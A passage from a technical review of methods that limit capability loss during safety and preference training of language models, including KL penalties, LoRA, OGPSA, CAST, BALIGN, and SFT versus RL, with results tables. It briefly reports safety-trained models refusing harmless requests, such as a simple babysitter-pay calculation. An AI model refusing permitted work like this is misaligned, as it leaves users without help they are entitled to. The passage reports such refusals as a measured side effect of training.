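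For q = 0.5, this gives 73% at β = 1 and over 99.99% at β = 0.1. The corresponding limits under forward KL are 71% and 95%. A strong penalty on prompts where behavior should change therefore causes intransigence even with perfect training, but a weak one causes little. The measured benefit of CoKL over forward KL was also modest and came mostly from chat.

Two further experiments show that a lower KL divergence or a better score can be misleading. In *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026), raising the penalty from 0 to 0.1 cut the divergence from about 1.0 to 0.3, while accuracy stayed at about 54%. If guessing would score 50%, the model had learned little about the preferences, so the result does not show that the penalty reduces drift without harming learning. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) reports DPO runs trained on the model's judgments of its own answers. The model solved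 5.06% of problems on the first attempt at the usual β of 0.1 and 13.56% in the best run, at β = 5. This is probably because the judgments were noisy and a stronger penalty limited the damage from training on them. Even the best DPO run did worse than SFT.

Reinforcement learning can also be controlled without limiting drift from a fixed model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from penalizing large gradients than from a KL penalty, in both RLHF and mathematics training. It also discusses periodically resetting the reference model to the current model. With resets, the KL penalty still limits how fast the model drifts but no longer limits its total distance from the original, so it protects old abilities less.

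### LoRA as a constraint

LoRA adds no penalty to the loss. It restricts each weight matrix's change to a few directions but doesn't limit the size of the change. Whether this reduces forgetting for the same gain on the fine-tuning objective depends on the task and the settings.

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics. On programming instructions, LoRA with a rank of 256 reached nearly the same best score as full fine-tuning (0.498 against 0.497) and forgot less. On mathematics instructions, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. In the translation experiment, LoRA lost 5.5 points on general tests and full fine-tuning lost 11.0, with almost the same translation quality. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that some choices of learning rate and scaling factor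 make LoRA forget more, even when accuracy on the new task is nearly identical. Full fine-tuning also did better in a later comparison over a range of learning rates.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer a theory of when LoRA should work. In their linear model, the old and new tasks use perpendicular input directions, and the new task's data contains slight noise in the old task's directions. Full fine-tuning eventually sets the old task's weights to zero, because all they do for the new task is let noise through. LoRA of rank r can change only r directions. If the new task needs r_new of them, the rest are available for erasing the old task, whose loss is at most about

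C (r − r_new) / D

C is the loss from forgetting the old task completely. D is high when the old ability is spread evenly over many directions. With one spare direction, the bound is 83% of C if D is 1.2, but less than 1% of C if D is 118.5.

If safety needs few directions and reasoning uses many, the theory fits their finding that a rank of 1 was enough to make reasoning models safe with little loss of capability. They suggest that LoRA failed on an ordinary instruction-tuned model because following instructions is a simpler ability than reasoning, but they didn't measure how many directions it uses.

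*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun et al.) also used ordinary instruction-tuned models, and LoRA again did poorly. The table gives each model's safety score on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, followed by its IFEval score for following instructions.

| Safety training | Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | Qwen2.5 7B, all weights | Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
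| None | 56.6 / 67.3 | – | 44.8 / 64.3 | – |
| SFT | 97.3 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 51.2 | 90.5 / 57.3 | 95.5 / 51.4 |
| DPO | 97.7 / 41.2 | 87.4 / 59.0 | 63.6 / 63.2 | 69.0 / 61.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.9 / 43.3 | 99.9 / 16.8 | 95.5 / 51.9 | 100.0 / 29.4 |

LoRA preserved more instruction following in only one of the six comparisons, DPO on Llama, where it also improved safety less. Training with SFT and DPO in sequence made both models almost perfectly safe on this test but cut their IFEval scores by more than half. Llama's GPQA score also fell to 10.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that had only lost knowledge would still guess, so refusals or unreadable answers probably caused much of the drop. The results cover only one LoRA configuration for each type of training, and a lower learning rate or fewer steps might have prevented the largest losses.

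## Gradient projection and selection of training data

Penalties and LoRA restrict how far or where a model's weights can move. Two methods from 2026 instead change the updates or the training data. Orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA) removes the part of each safety update that would affect chosen abilities. BALIGN keeps the ordinary update and selects preference pairs that seem unlikely to cause forgetting. Both start from instruction-tuned models, which have already had some alignment training, so the capability losses reported below are only those caused by further alignment.

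### Removing part of the safety gradient

Sun and colleagues first posted *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* in February 2026 and have since revised it. OGPSA targets gradient conflict, which they treat as only one source of the alignment tax. The developer first picks a small reference dataset for an ability worth keeping. Let g_ref be the gradient of the loss on that data. To first order, a small change d in the weights changes this loss by ⟨g_ref, d⟩, so the loss stays the same if d is perpendicular to g_ref. With several reference datasets, d has to be perpendicular to every gradient, and therefore to the whole subspace they span. OGPSA converts the reference gradients into perpendicular unit vectors u₁, u₂ and so on, then replaces the safety gradient with

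g̃ = g_safe − Σ ⟨g_safe, uⱼ⟩ uⱼ

Suppose a model has two weights, with a safety gradient of (3, 4) and a reference gradient of (1, 0). Their inner product is 3, so OGPSA subtracts (3, 0) and trains on (0, 4). A step of size η then leaves the reference loss unchanged and lowers the safety loss by 16η, compared with 25η for the original gradient. Sun and colleagues prove that no other direction that leaves the reference loss unchanged lowers the safety loss faster.

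OGPSA applies the same projection whether the safety and reference gradients agree or conflict. In this example they agreed, so the original step would also have lowered the reference loss by 3η, and the projection removed that improvement. If the safety gradient had been (−3, 4), the original step would have raised the reference loss by 3η, and the projection would again have given (0, 4).

In the main experiments, the reference data were 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. OGPSA therefore removed at most two directions from a space with billions of dimensions. It recomputed these directions every 30 steps in SFT and every 5 steps in DPO.

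Recomputing the gradient during training is essential, probably because of the near-zero gradients that can also weaken EWC. *Sculpting Subspaces* (Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2025) points out that once a model has learned a task well, forgetting comes mainly from the second-order term, ½dᵀHd, where d is the change in parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the loss is 50x² and the model sits at x = 0, the gradient is zero, but moving x by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. A first-order condition computed at the start would miss this increase. As training moves the model away from x = 0, the gradient becomes nonzero, and a new estimate can detect it.

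OGPSA's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fit this account. Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% before safety training and 1.57% after ordinary DPO. With OGPSA, it scored 1.50% when the reference directions were computed only once, so the projection gave no protection. It scored 3.35% when they were recomputed every five steps.

### Safety and capability after projection

The table gives averages calculated from the paper's individual scores. The safety score averages four tests of whether the model refuses or resists harmful requests. The capability score averages six tests, including factual questions, science, instruction following and language understanding. Each pair lists the safety score first.

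| Safety training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 / 56.9 | 62.7 / 49.3 |
| SFT | 85.4 / 53.7 | 79.8 / 47.0 |
| SFT with OGPSA | 83.1 / 55.7 | 80.1 / 48.7 |
| DPO | 72.6 / 55.3 | 72.9 / 40.4 |
| DPO with OGPSA | 78.9 / 56.5 | 73.8 / 49.2 |
| SFT, then DPO | 88.4 / 51.8 | 79.7 / 43.1 |
| SFT, then DPO, with OGPSA | 87.8 / 55.0 | 80.0 / 47.9 |

OGPSA removed at least three fifths of the capability loss in every comparison, and nearly all of it for Llama with DPO. Average safety fell by more than a point only once, for Qwen with SFT. The safety averages combine gains on some tests with losses on others. In Llama's sequential run, the score on toxic real-world conversations dropped from 59.4 to 45.8 with OGPSA, while the score on requests involving stereotypes rose from 72.6 to 88.1. The safety tests also contain no harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so they don't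 measure whether the models refuse too much.

The paper's headline figure is an "average gain", the mean percentage change from the starting model over all ten tests, safety and capability together. It rises from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen's sequential training. Tests with low starting scores therefore dominate the average. On the toxic conversations, Qwen's score went from 16.0 to 65.8 in ordinary training, a 311% increase that alone contributes 31 of the 33.98 points.

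SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points that OGPSA adds to the average gain, even though Qwen's scores on it differ little, at 0.53% after ordinary sequential training and 3.03% with OGPSA. Without SimpleQA, the average gain would go from 47.1% to 48.5%. The separate capability average, which rises from 51.8 to 55.0, is a fairer summary, and instruction following contributes most to that rise. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average gain alongside the individual scores.

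Other remedies did worse in the same experiments. For Qwen with SFT, weight interpolation reached almost the same capability as OGPSA (55.5) but much lower safety (73.6). Mixing in 10,000 general examples lowered safety to 68.4 and left capability at 52.0, below ordinary SFT. Those examples contained answers from other models, and replaying text from another source had also backfired in the Verilog experiment. A projection method from 2021 came close to OGPSA, with 83.6 for safety and 54.5 for capability. The experiments tested each remedy at only one setting, so they don't compare full trade-off curves between safety and capability.

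OGPSA needs little data but takes longer than SFT. SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes, OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes, and training with the general examples took 4 hours 5 minutes.

### Conflicts in individual attention heads

OGPSA applies one projection to all the weights together. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, argue that the conflict is concentrated in certain attention heads, the components that let a model draw information from earlier tokens. Their method, CAST, gives each head a conflict score before any safety training:

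conflict = ½(1 − cos(g_safe, g_util)) × exp(h_util − h_safe)

The first factor is 0 if the safety and capability gradients for that head point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions. For the second factor, the researchers switch the head off and measure how much general accuracy and refusals change. They rank all heads from 0 to 1 on each effect, which gives h_util for accuracy and h_safe for refusals. If a head's two gradients are perpendicular and it ranks at 0.9 for capability and 0.1 for safety, its score is 1.11. If the ranks were reversed, its score would be 0.22.

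CAST then trains only the quarter of heads with the lowest scores. The team also combined CAST with PCGrad, a projection method that alters the safety gradient only where it conflicts with the capability gradient. Each pair below lists average capability on four knowledge and mathematics tests, followed by average safety on three tests.

| Heads trained | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
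| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |
| All, with PCGrad | 59.7 / 89.8 | 74.1 / 77.0 | 38.6 / 58.9 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter, with PCGrad | 64.8 / 89.7 | 74.2 / 80.4 | 36.5 / 65.4 |

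Much of the benefit of head selection comes from training fewer heads. On Llama, training a random quarter of the heads kept 21 points more capability than training all of them, and choosing the low-conflict quarter added another 3.5. Combining head selection with projection clearly helped on Llama. On Qwen, it improved safety but not capability compared with projection on all heads. On Mistral, it improved safety but reduced capability, so the paper's statement that the combination dominates across all three models is too strong.

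The evidence that a small group of heads causes the damage is also weaker than the title suggests. Training each quarter of Qwen's heads separately reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 91% to 36%, 30% and 30% for the three higher-conflict quarters, and to 84% for the lowest. By that measure, most heads were harmful to train. The gradients also weren't strongly opposed. In the quarter of Llama's heads where they conflicted most, the average cosine was about −0.26, where −1 means opposite directions.

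Some of the drop in mathematics performance came from changes in how models answered, or whether they answered at all. One fully trained model stopped writing out its working and guessed a wrong total. It also refused to calculate what a babysitter paid $12 an hour earns in 50 minutes. CAST may therefore be protecting the model's usual way of answering more than its mathematical knowledge.

### Measuring the risk in a preference pair

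Kim and colleagues, in their August 2026 paper on BALIGN, look for the cause of forgetting in the preference data. They measure F, the alignment tax averaged over five capability tests, and R, the alignment gain, which is the rise in preference accuracy. Preference accuracy here is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the better response a higher probability. They aim to choose a subset of pairs that maximizes R − F, which weights gain and loss equally.

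Preference accuracy is a coarse measure. Suppose the log-probabilities of the better and worse responses start at −200 and −100. Training could narrow that gap from 100 to 10, and the pair would still count as wrong. Total log-probability also tends to be lower for longer responses. Finally, the measure doesn't evaluate any text the model writes.

BALIGN scores each pair on three features. The reference margin is the average log-probability per token of the better response minus that of the worse one, under the starting model. If the margin is large and positive, the model already prefers the right response and has little to learn. DPO still trains on such a pair, because every pair begins with the same weight in its gradient. If the margin is large and negative, training has to overturn a strong preference, which may take a large change in the weights. The risk score is

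α max(0, −margin) + (1 − α) max(0, margin)

For Llama, α is 0.25, so a positive margin counts as three times as risky as a negative margin of the same size.

The second feature is the difference in length. The DPO margin m adds up log-ratios over every token, so it splits into two terms:

m = r̄ (ℓ_w − ℓ_l) + (r_w − r_l) ℓ̄

Here r_w and r_l are the average log-ratios per token for the better and worse responses, ℓ_w and ℓ_l are their lengths, and a bar marks the mean over the two responses. If the better response has 300 tokens, the worse has 100, and every token's log-ratio is 0.01, then m is 2 even though training has not favored the better response per token. The model can therefore reduce its loss by making long text more probable in general. Longer responses also contribute larger gradients.

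The third feature, TF-IDF similarity, measures how much vocabulary a pair shares with a collection of general-capability data, giving more weight to distinctive words. Kim and colleagues reason that shared vocabulary means overlapping gradients, and that overlapping gradients cause interference. The second inference is doubtful, because gradients that affect the same weights can point in similar directions as well as opposing ones, and replay works because training on similar data preserves an ability.

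### Does forgetting rise with the risk score?

To test the features, the team sorted a human preference dataset by each score in turn, divided it into five equal buckets, and trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on each bucket. The table gives F, then R, in percentage points.

| Bucket | Reference margin | Length difference | TF-IDF similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest risk) | 0.08 / 3.33 | 0.38 / 3.20 | 0.95 / 3.80 |
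| 2 | 0.37 / 3.46 | 0.82 / 2.95 | 1.43 / 3.93 |
| 3 | 0.52 / 4.02 | 1.77 / 2.26 | 0.73 / 3.42 |
| 4 | 0.84 / 3.33 | 1.35 / 3.20 | 0.84 / 2.61 |
| 5 (highest risk) | 3.48 / 1.75 | 2.19 / 3.12 | 0.85 / 1.67 |

Forgetting rises steadily only for the reference margin, and most of that rise comes in the last bucket. For length difference, it rises overall but dips at the fourth bucket. TF-IDF similarity doesn't predict forgetting, contrary to the argument about interference. It does predict alignment gain, which is what the paper uses it for. That gain falls by more than half between the second bucket and the fifth.

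Small differences in the table mean little. One of the five capability tests, HumanEval, has 164 programming problems, so each problem moves F by 0.12. The gap between the first two margin buckets is equivalent to fewer than three HumanEval problems. The researchers also set α after observing that positive margins did more harm, so the ordering of the margin buckets isn't an entirely independent test of the theory.

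### BALIGN against other ways of selecting data

BALIGN rescales the three scores, adds them with an adjustable weight on similarity, and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest total. Selective DPO keeps pairs that are easy to learn. OGS applies OGPSA's principle to data selection, keeping pairs whose gradients are perpendicular to a capability gradient. The comparison below again lists F first, then R.

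| Training pairs | Llama, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen, helpfulness | Qwen, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.35 / 3.76 | 5.42 / 8.67 | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.49 / 8.06 |
| Random 5% | 2.09 / 3.16 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.70 / 3.46 |
| OGS, 5% | 1.07 / 2.09 | 1.62 / 6.17 | 0.83 / −0.26 | 2.03 / 3.94 |
| Selective DPO, 5% | 5.18 / 5.64 | 5.41 / 10.53 | 2.19 / 3.37 | 3.42 / 8.91 |
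| BALIGN, 5% | 0.86 / 4.61 | 0.93 / 10.82 | 0.38 / 3.39 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

Training with BALIGN caused less forgetting than training on all the pairs and gave slightly more alignment gain in every column. But training on a random 5% of the pairs achieved 58% to 97% of BALIGN's reduction in forgetting. With the same batch size and number of passes, training on 5% of the helpfulness data takes about 50 steps instead of about 1,000, and a model that trains less tends to forget less. The two selection methods differed more in alignment gain, where BALIGN was higher by 1.5 points on each helpfulness test and by 3.8 and 4.9 points on harmlessness. BALIGN is therefore best seen as a way to get most of the alignment gain from very little training.

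Selective DPO's 5% subset did about as much damage as the full dataset in three of the four columns and more in the fourth, so a small dataset doesn't guarantee low forgetting. OGS did no better than random selection on harmlessness and learned less on helpfulness. OGS was designed for SFT data, so this is weak evidence against projection, but it suggests that choosing examples with perpendicular gradients is a poor substitute for projecting the gradient during training.

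### Abilities outside the reference set

OGPSA guarantees only the loss on its reference data, which covered helpful chat and factual accuracy. Two of the capability tests are less similar to that data: MMLU, and AdvGLUE, which tests language understanding on deliberately altered text. The table shows each score after ordinary safety training, followed by the score after safety training with OGPSA.

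| Safety training | Qwen, MMLU | Qwen, AdvGLUE | Llama, MMLU | Llama, AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 77.6 | 71.1 | 46.3 |
| SFT | 72.0 → 73.2 | 69.5 → 69.7 | 70.0 → 70.9 | 41.9 → 43.6 |
| DPO | 73.4 → 72.8 | 74.6 → 74.1 | 66.2 → 71.6 | 33.2 → 49.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.1 → 70.6 | 66.9 → 72.4 | 69.0 → 70.0 | 34.5 → 43.7 |

OGPSA raised nine of the twelve scores, so some protection extends beyond the reference set, but that protection is unreliable. The three scores that fell were all on Qwen, and OGPSA restored 0.2 of the 8 points that Qwen had lost on AdvGLUE after SFT.

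With 200 school mathematics problems as the only reference data, Qwen's SimpleQA score after SFT was 3.44%, compared with 3.61% with the usual references and 0.79% without projection. Mathematics problems contain almost none of the facts that SimpleQA tests, so the projection was probably protecting something broader, such as a tendency to answer directly instead of declining. If so, OGPSA may generalize well when safety training has hidden an ability, but less well when it has overwritten specific knowledge. The choice of reference data still mattered for instruction following, which recovered from 57.3 to 60.6 with the mathematics problems and to 63.0 with the usual data.

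Head selection also depends on its reference data. Cai and colleagues computed their conflict scores on MMLU questions, and training the low-conflict heads still lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 10 points. When they used GSM8K questions instead, the lowest-conflict quarter of heads was no longer the best to train. Llama scored 63% on GSM8K after training that quarter and 83% after training the second-lowest. The researchers think that switching off one head rarely breaks a chain of reasoning, so their score underrates heads that matter for reasoning.

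Adding more reference data is the obvious remedy, but it can restrict safety training. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect each layer's outputs instead of a loss. If the columns of K are a layer's inputs on reference text, they restrict the weight change Δ so that ΔK = 0. Then

(W + Δ)K = WK

so the layer responds to those inputs exactly as before, however large the step. In practice few directions are completely unused, and the method treats rarely used ones as free. As the reference sample grew from 500 to 2,000 examples, the models kept more capability but became less safe, because fewer free directions remained. A layer's inputs have only a few thousand dimensions, so this method can run out of room. OGPSA, which removes two directions from billions, is more likely to miss an ability than to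 run out of room.

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, give a theoretical reason to expect such gaps. They argue that a model stores far more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and a modest sample of general data never activates the rare ones. They raise this as a problem for methods that mix general data into training, but it applies at least as much to a subspace estimated from 400 examples.

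Models can still lose capabilities when gradient projection uses no reference data. Nayak and colleagues protect the directions in which each weight matrix acts most strongly, assuming that these hold the important knowledge. After training on the eight TRACE tasks, their Llama 2 model scored slightly higher on MMLU than before, but its GSM8K score fell from 26.1 to 7.7. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) proposes estimating the missing pretraining gradient instead.

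Whether BALIGN's low forgetting extends beyond the benchmarks used to develop it is largely untested. Kim and colleagues took the general-capability data, the validation set for tuning the risk scores and the final test questions from the same group of benchmarks. The method may depend on these benchmarks less than this overlap suggests, because the two features that predict forgetting, margin and length, use only the starting model and the preference pairs. Testing the selected models on translation or long documents, without changing the risk scores, would show whether the low forgetting extends to these tasks.

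## Supervised and reinforcement learning compared: does distance from the starting model predict forgetting?

Gradient projection protects an ability only if the developer has data that represents it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed a way to predict forgetting without such data. They found that a model forgets more the further its answers on the new task move from the original model's answers. They also argued that this distance explains why reinforcement learning (RL) forgets less than SFT. Later experiments have challenged both claims.

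### Sweeps of SFT and RL runs

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings. The RL runs on the language model used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes the better ones more likely. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT runs trained on correct answers from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o.

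In the RL runs, scores on six general benchmarks barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. SFT reached similar accuracy but lost earlier abilities, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. Under SFT on chemistry, models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all had the same trade-off between new-task accuracy and earlier abilities. The published frontiers are somewhat idealized because the team kept only runs within 2 points of the frontier and fitted a smooth curve to them.

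To find out what predicts forgetting, they used a much smaller network that they could train hundreds of times. It first learned to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, counting any even label as correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. Forgetting was the loss of accuracy on clothing. The best predictor was

average over new-task inputs x of KL( π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x) )

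where π₀ is the original model and π the trained one. A quadratic curve in this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), with SFT and RL runs on the same curve. The opposite direction of KL did almost as well, at 0.93. Measures of how far the weights had moved reached at most 0.58, even when the team weighted them by Fisher information from the old task, as EWC does. For the language models, R² was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues put the difference down to noise in estimating KL and accuracy.

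### SFT on the closest correct answers

A correlation like this could arise because aggressive training raises both KL and forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore changed the training labels directly. For each digit, they calculated the label distribution that is always correct and otherwise as close as possible to the original network's output. They call this the oracle distribution. It drops the wrong answers and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the original network gives these invented probabilities for an even digit:

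| Label | Original network | Oracle | Every even digit labeled "0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 30% | 50% | 0% |
| "8" | 20% | 33% | 0% |
| "0" | 10% | 17% | 100% |
| Odd digits | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Both sets of labels are fully correct. The oracle's KL divergence from the original network, KL(labels ‖ original), is log(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51. For the last column, which matches one of the team's SFT conditions, it is log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30.

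SFT on oracle labels forgot less than RL, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off. Since changing only the labels let SFT match or beat RL, the difference must come from the answers each method trains on rather than from some special protection against forgetting in RL's algorithm. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because it comes from an intervention, but both tests used only the small network.

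RL tends toward the oracle distribution because it samples from the current model and reinforces the correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this process converges to the fully correct model closest to the original if answers are either right or wrong and the set of models that training can reach has a certain geometric shape. They acknowledge that neural networks generally don't meet the second condition.

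### Training on the model's own answers

A similar experiment on language models gave a less clear result. Chen and colleagues (posted October 2025, presented at ICML 2026) compared GRPO with two kinds of SFT. Ordinary SFT used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while Self-SFT used the model's own correct answers from before training. The table compares ordinary SFT with GRPO. Each pair gives the gain on the target task, then the average drop on other tasks. In Countdown, the model must write an equation that produces a given number.

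| Target task | Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

GRPO forgot far less than SFT in all six comparisons. On instruction following, SFT also gained about 7 points more, so some of its extra forgetting there may come from learning more. The models also got worse at ordinary conversation after SFT. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to 23.5% after SFT on instruction following and to zero after SFT on Countdown, but stayed above 41% after GRPO on each of the three tasks. A win rate of zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable replies, though it may still have had the underlying knowledge.

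Self-SFT is the closest available equivalent of the oracle test, because sampling from the original model and discarding wrong answers gives exactly the oracle distribution. Yet when the 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on MMLU, its average drop on other tasks was 34.6 points with self-SFT, compared with 28.9 with ordinary SFT and 0.3 with GRPO. Starting with the closest correct answers was therefore not enough to prevent forgetting. One likely reason is that each prompt had at most five sampled answers. Over two passes, a model can learn those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from, and so move further than it needs to. The learning rate for the small models was also high, at 10⁻⁴.

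Chen and colleagues had two Qwen models write new answers at the start of each training pass. SFT on these answers reached accuracy at least comparable to ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit of on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model being trained, without generating new responses at every step.

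Other features of RL mattered less. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO left the trade-off between learning and forgetting about the same, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm, usually learned less than GRPO but forgot almost as little. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues tested the effect of on-policy data separately from the effect of training against wrong answers. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from fixed pairs of good and bad answers, behaved like SFT.

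### KL as a predictor in other experiments

Chen and colleagues also measured KL for their two smallest models, using 100 test examples per estimate. Each pair below gives the average drop on other tasks, then the KL from the original model on the target task.

| Model and target task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction following | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
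| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, instruction following | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

The correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. GRPO has both the lowest KL and the smallest drop in every row, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. But between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the higher KL caused more forgetting in only two of the six rows. Without the GRPO results, the correlation falls to about 0.37.

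KL values also aren't comparable across tasks. Qwen had a KL of 34.9 after GRPO on Countdown and lost 0.9 points on other tasks. After self-SFT on MMLU, its KL was only 3.0, but it lost 14.0 points. A developer therefore couldn't set one safe KL limit for every kind of training.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal reported even weaker support in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (February 2026). They trained chat models on new documents and, for two of the models, correlated KL on those documents with losses in instruction following and mathematics. All four correlations were positive on synthetic news articles (0.22 to 0.54), but three of the four were negative on biomedical documents (−0.40 to −0.55).

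Each correlation rests on six data points, so none is statistically significant. A correlation of −0.55 from six points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.94 to +0.47. Forgetting was also milder on the biomedical documents, which left less variation to predict. For example, Llama's instruction-following score was 85.25% both before and after ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison also didn't include RL, and the contrast between RL and SFT accounts for much of the correlation in Chen and colleagues' results. The negative correlations therefore don't refute the KL account, but they give a developer little reason to choose between similar SFT methods by their KL.

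Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for an explanation in a model's attention heads. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on science questions, once with SFT and once with RL, and identified which heads it used to answer them. After RL, the model still used about 68% of the original heads, compared with 52% after SFT. The RL model also retained more of its earlier abilities, even though its KL divergence from the original model was larger than the SFT model's.

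This is a weaker challenge to Shenfeld and colleagues than it looks, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on the old tasks instead of the new one. They also started RL from the SFT model, so the experiment shows what RL adds after SFT. They identified the heads using chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, so preserving those heads doesn't show that the model kept the ones it needs for other abilities.

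### SFT with gentler settings

Other experiments challenge the claim that SFT necessarily causes more forgetting than RL. In November 2026, Joshi and colleagues revisited the case in which Llama 3.1 8B lost 38.5 points after SFT on MMLU. With a different learning rate and batch size, SFT matched GRPO's gain with essentially no loss of earlier abilities. They also trained a model on science questions and then on tool use. The original SFT settings erased much of what the model had learned about science, but gentler settings in the second stage preserved that knowledge about as well as self-distillation, an on-policy method.

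Padmanabhan and colleagues' results partly agree. Ordinary fine-tuning on the news articles raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score on questions about them by 25.4 points and lowered its mathematics score by the same amount. When they chose the learning rate to limit forgetting, the mathematics loss fell to 4.6 points, but the gain also fell, to 20.8.

These results make it hard to interpret comparisons that test each method at only one setting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT lowered general capability scores by 33.2 points on average. That is a fair measure of those models, but a lower learning rate might have given a very different figure. Shenfeld and colleagues did vary the learning rate, but the lowest they tried for SFT on language models was 10⁻⁵, so their frontier may understate how well SFT can do.

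Joshi and colleagues' findings suggest that off-policy training doesn't have to cause severe forgetting. They are consistent with the idea that KL predicts forgetting, since gentler training would normally keep a model closer to the original. RL may still be easier to use safely. In their comparison, self-distillation was less sensitive to its settings than SFT, although poor settings still caused substantial forgetting.

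Training can also keep a model close to its starting point without sampling answers. Padmanabhan and colleagues' own method has a copy of the original model predict each sentence after reading the preceding text, and trains the new model to make the same predictions without that text. On the news articles, it raised Qwen's score by 28.7 points and lowered its mathematics score by 5.5, a better trade-off than SFT at either learning rate.

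### Abilities that RL suppresses

RL can also make a model worse at other tasks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B on mathematics. RL improved mathematics in both, but many scores outside mathematics rose for one model and fell for the other. With Qwen, SFT did better than RL on GPQA, while Gemma got worse on every test outside mathematics after SFT. The demonstrations came from a larger Qwen model, so they were probably closer to what the smaller Qwen model would have written than to what Gemma would have. However, the SFT learning rate was 50 times the RL rate, and the team tried only one setting for each, so tuning could change the comparison.

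Some of RL's losses don't appear in ordinary accuracy scores. In the most common pattern, a model solved more problems on its first attempt after RL but fewer when it had 1,024 attempts. RL had made it more consistent while removing some rare successes. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct solution strategies in Qwen's answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one planning task, however, Qwen's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts.

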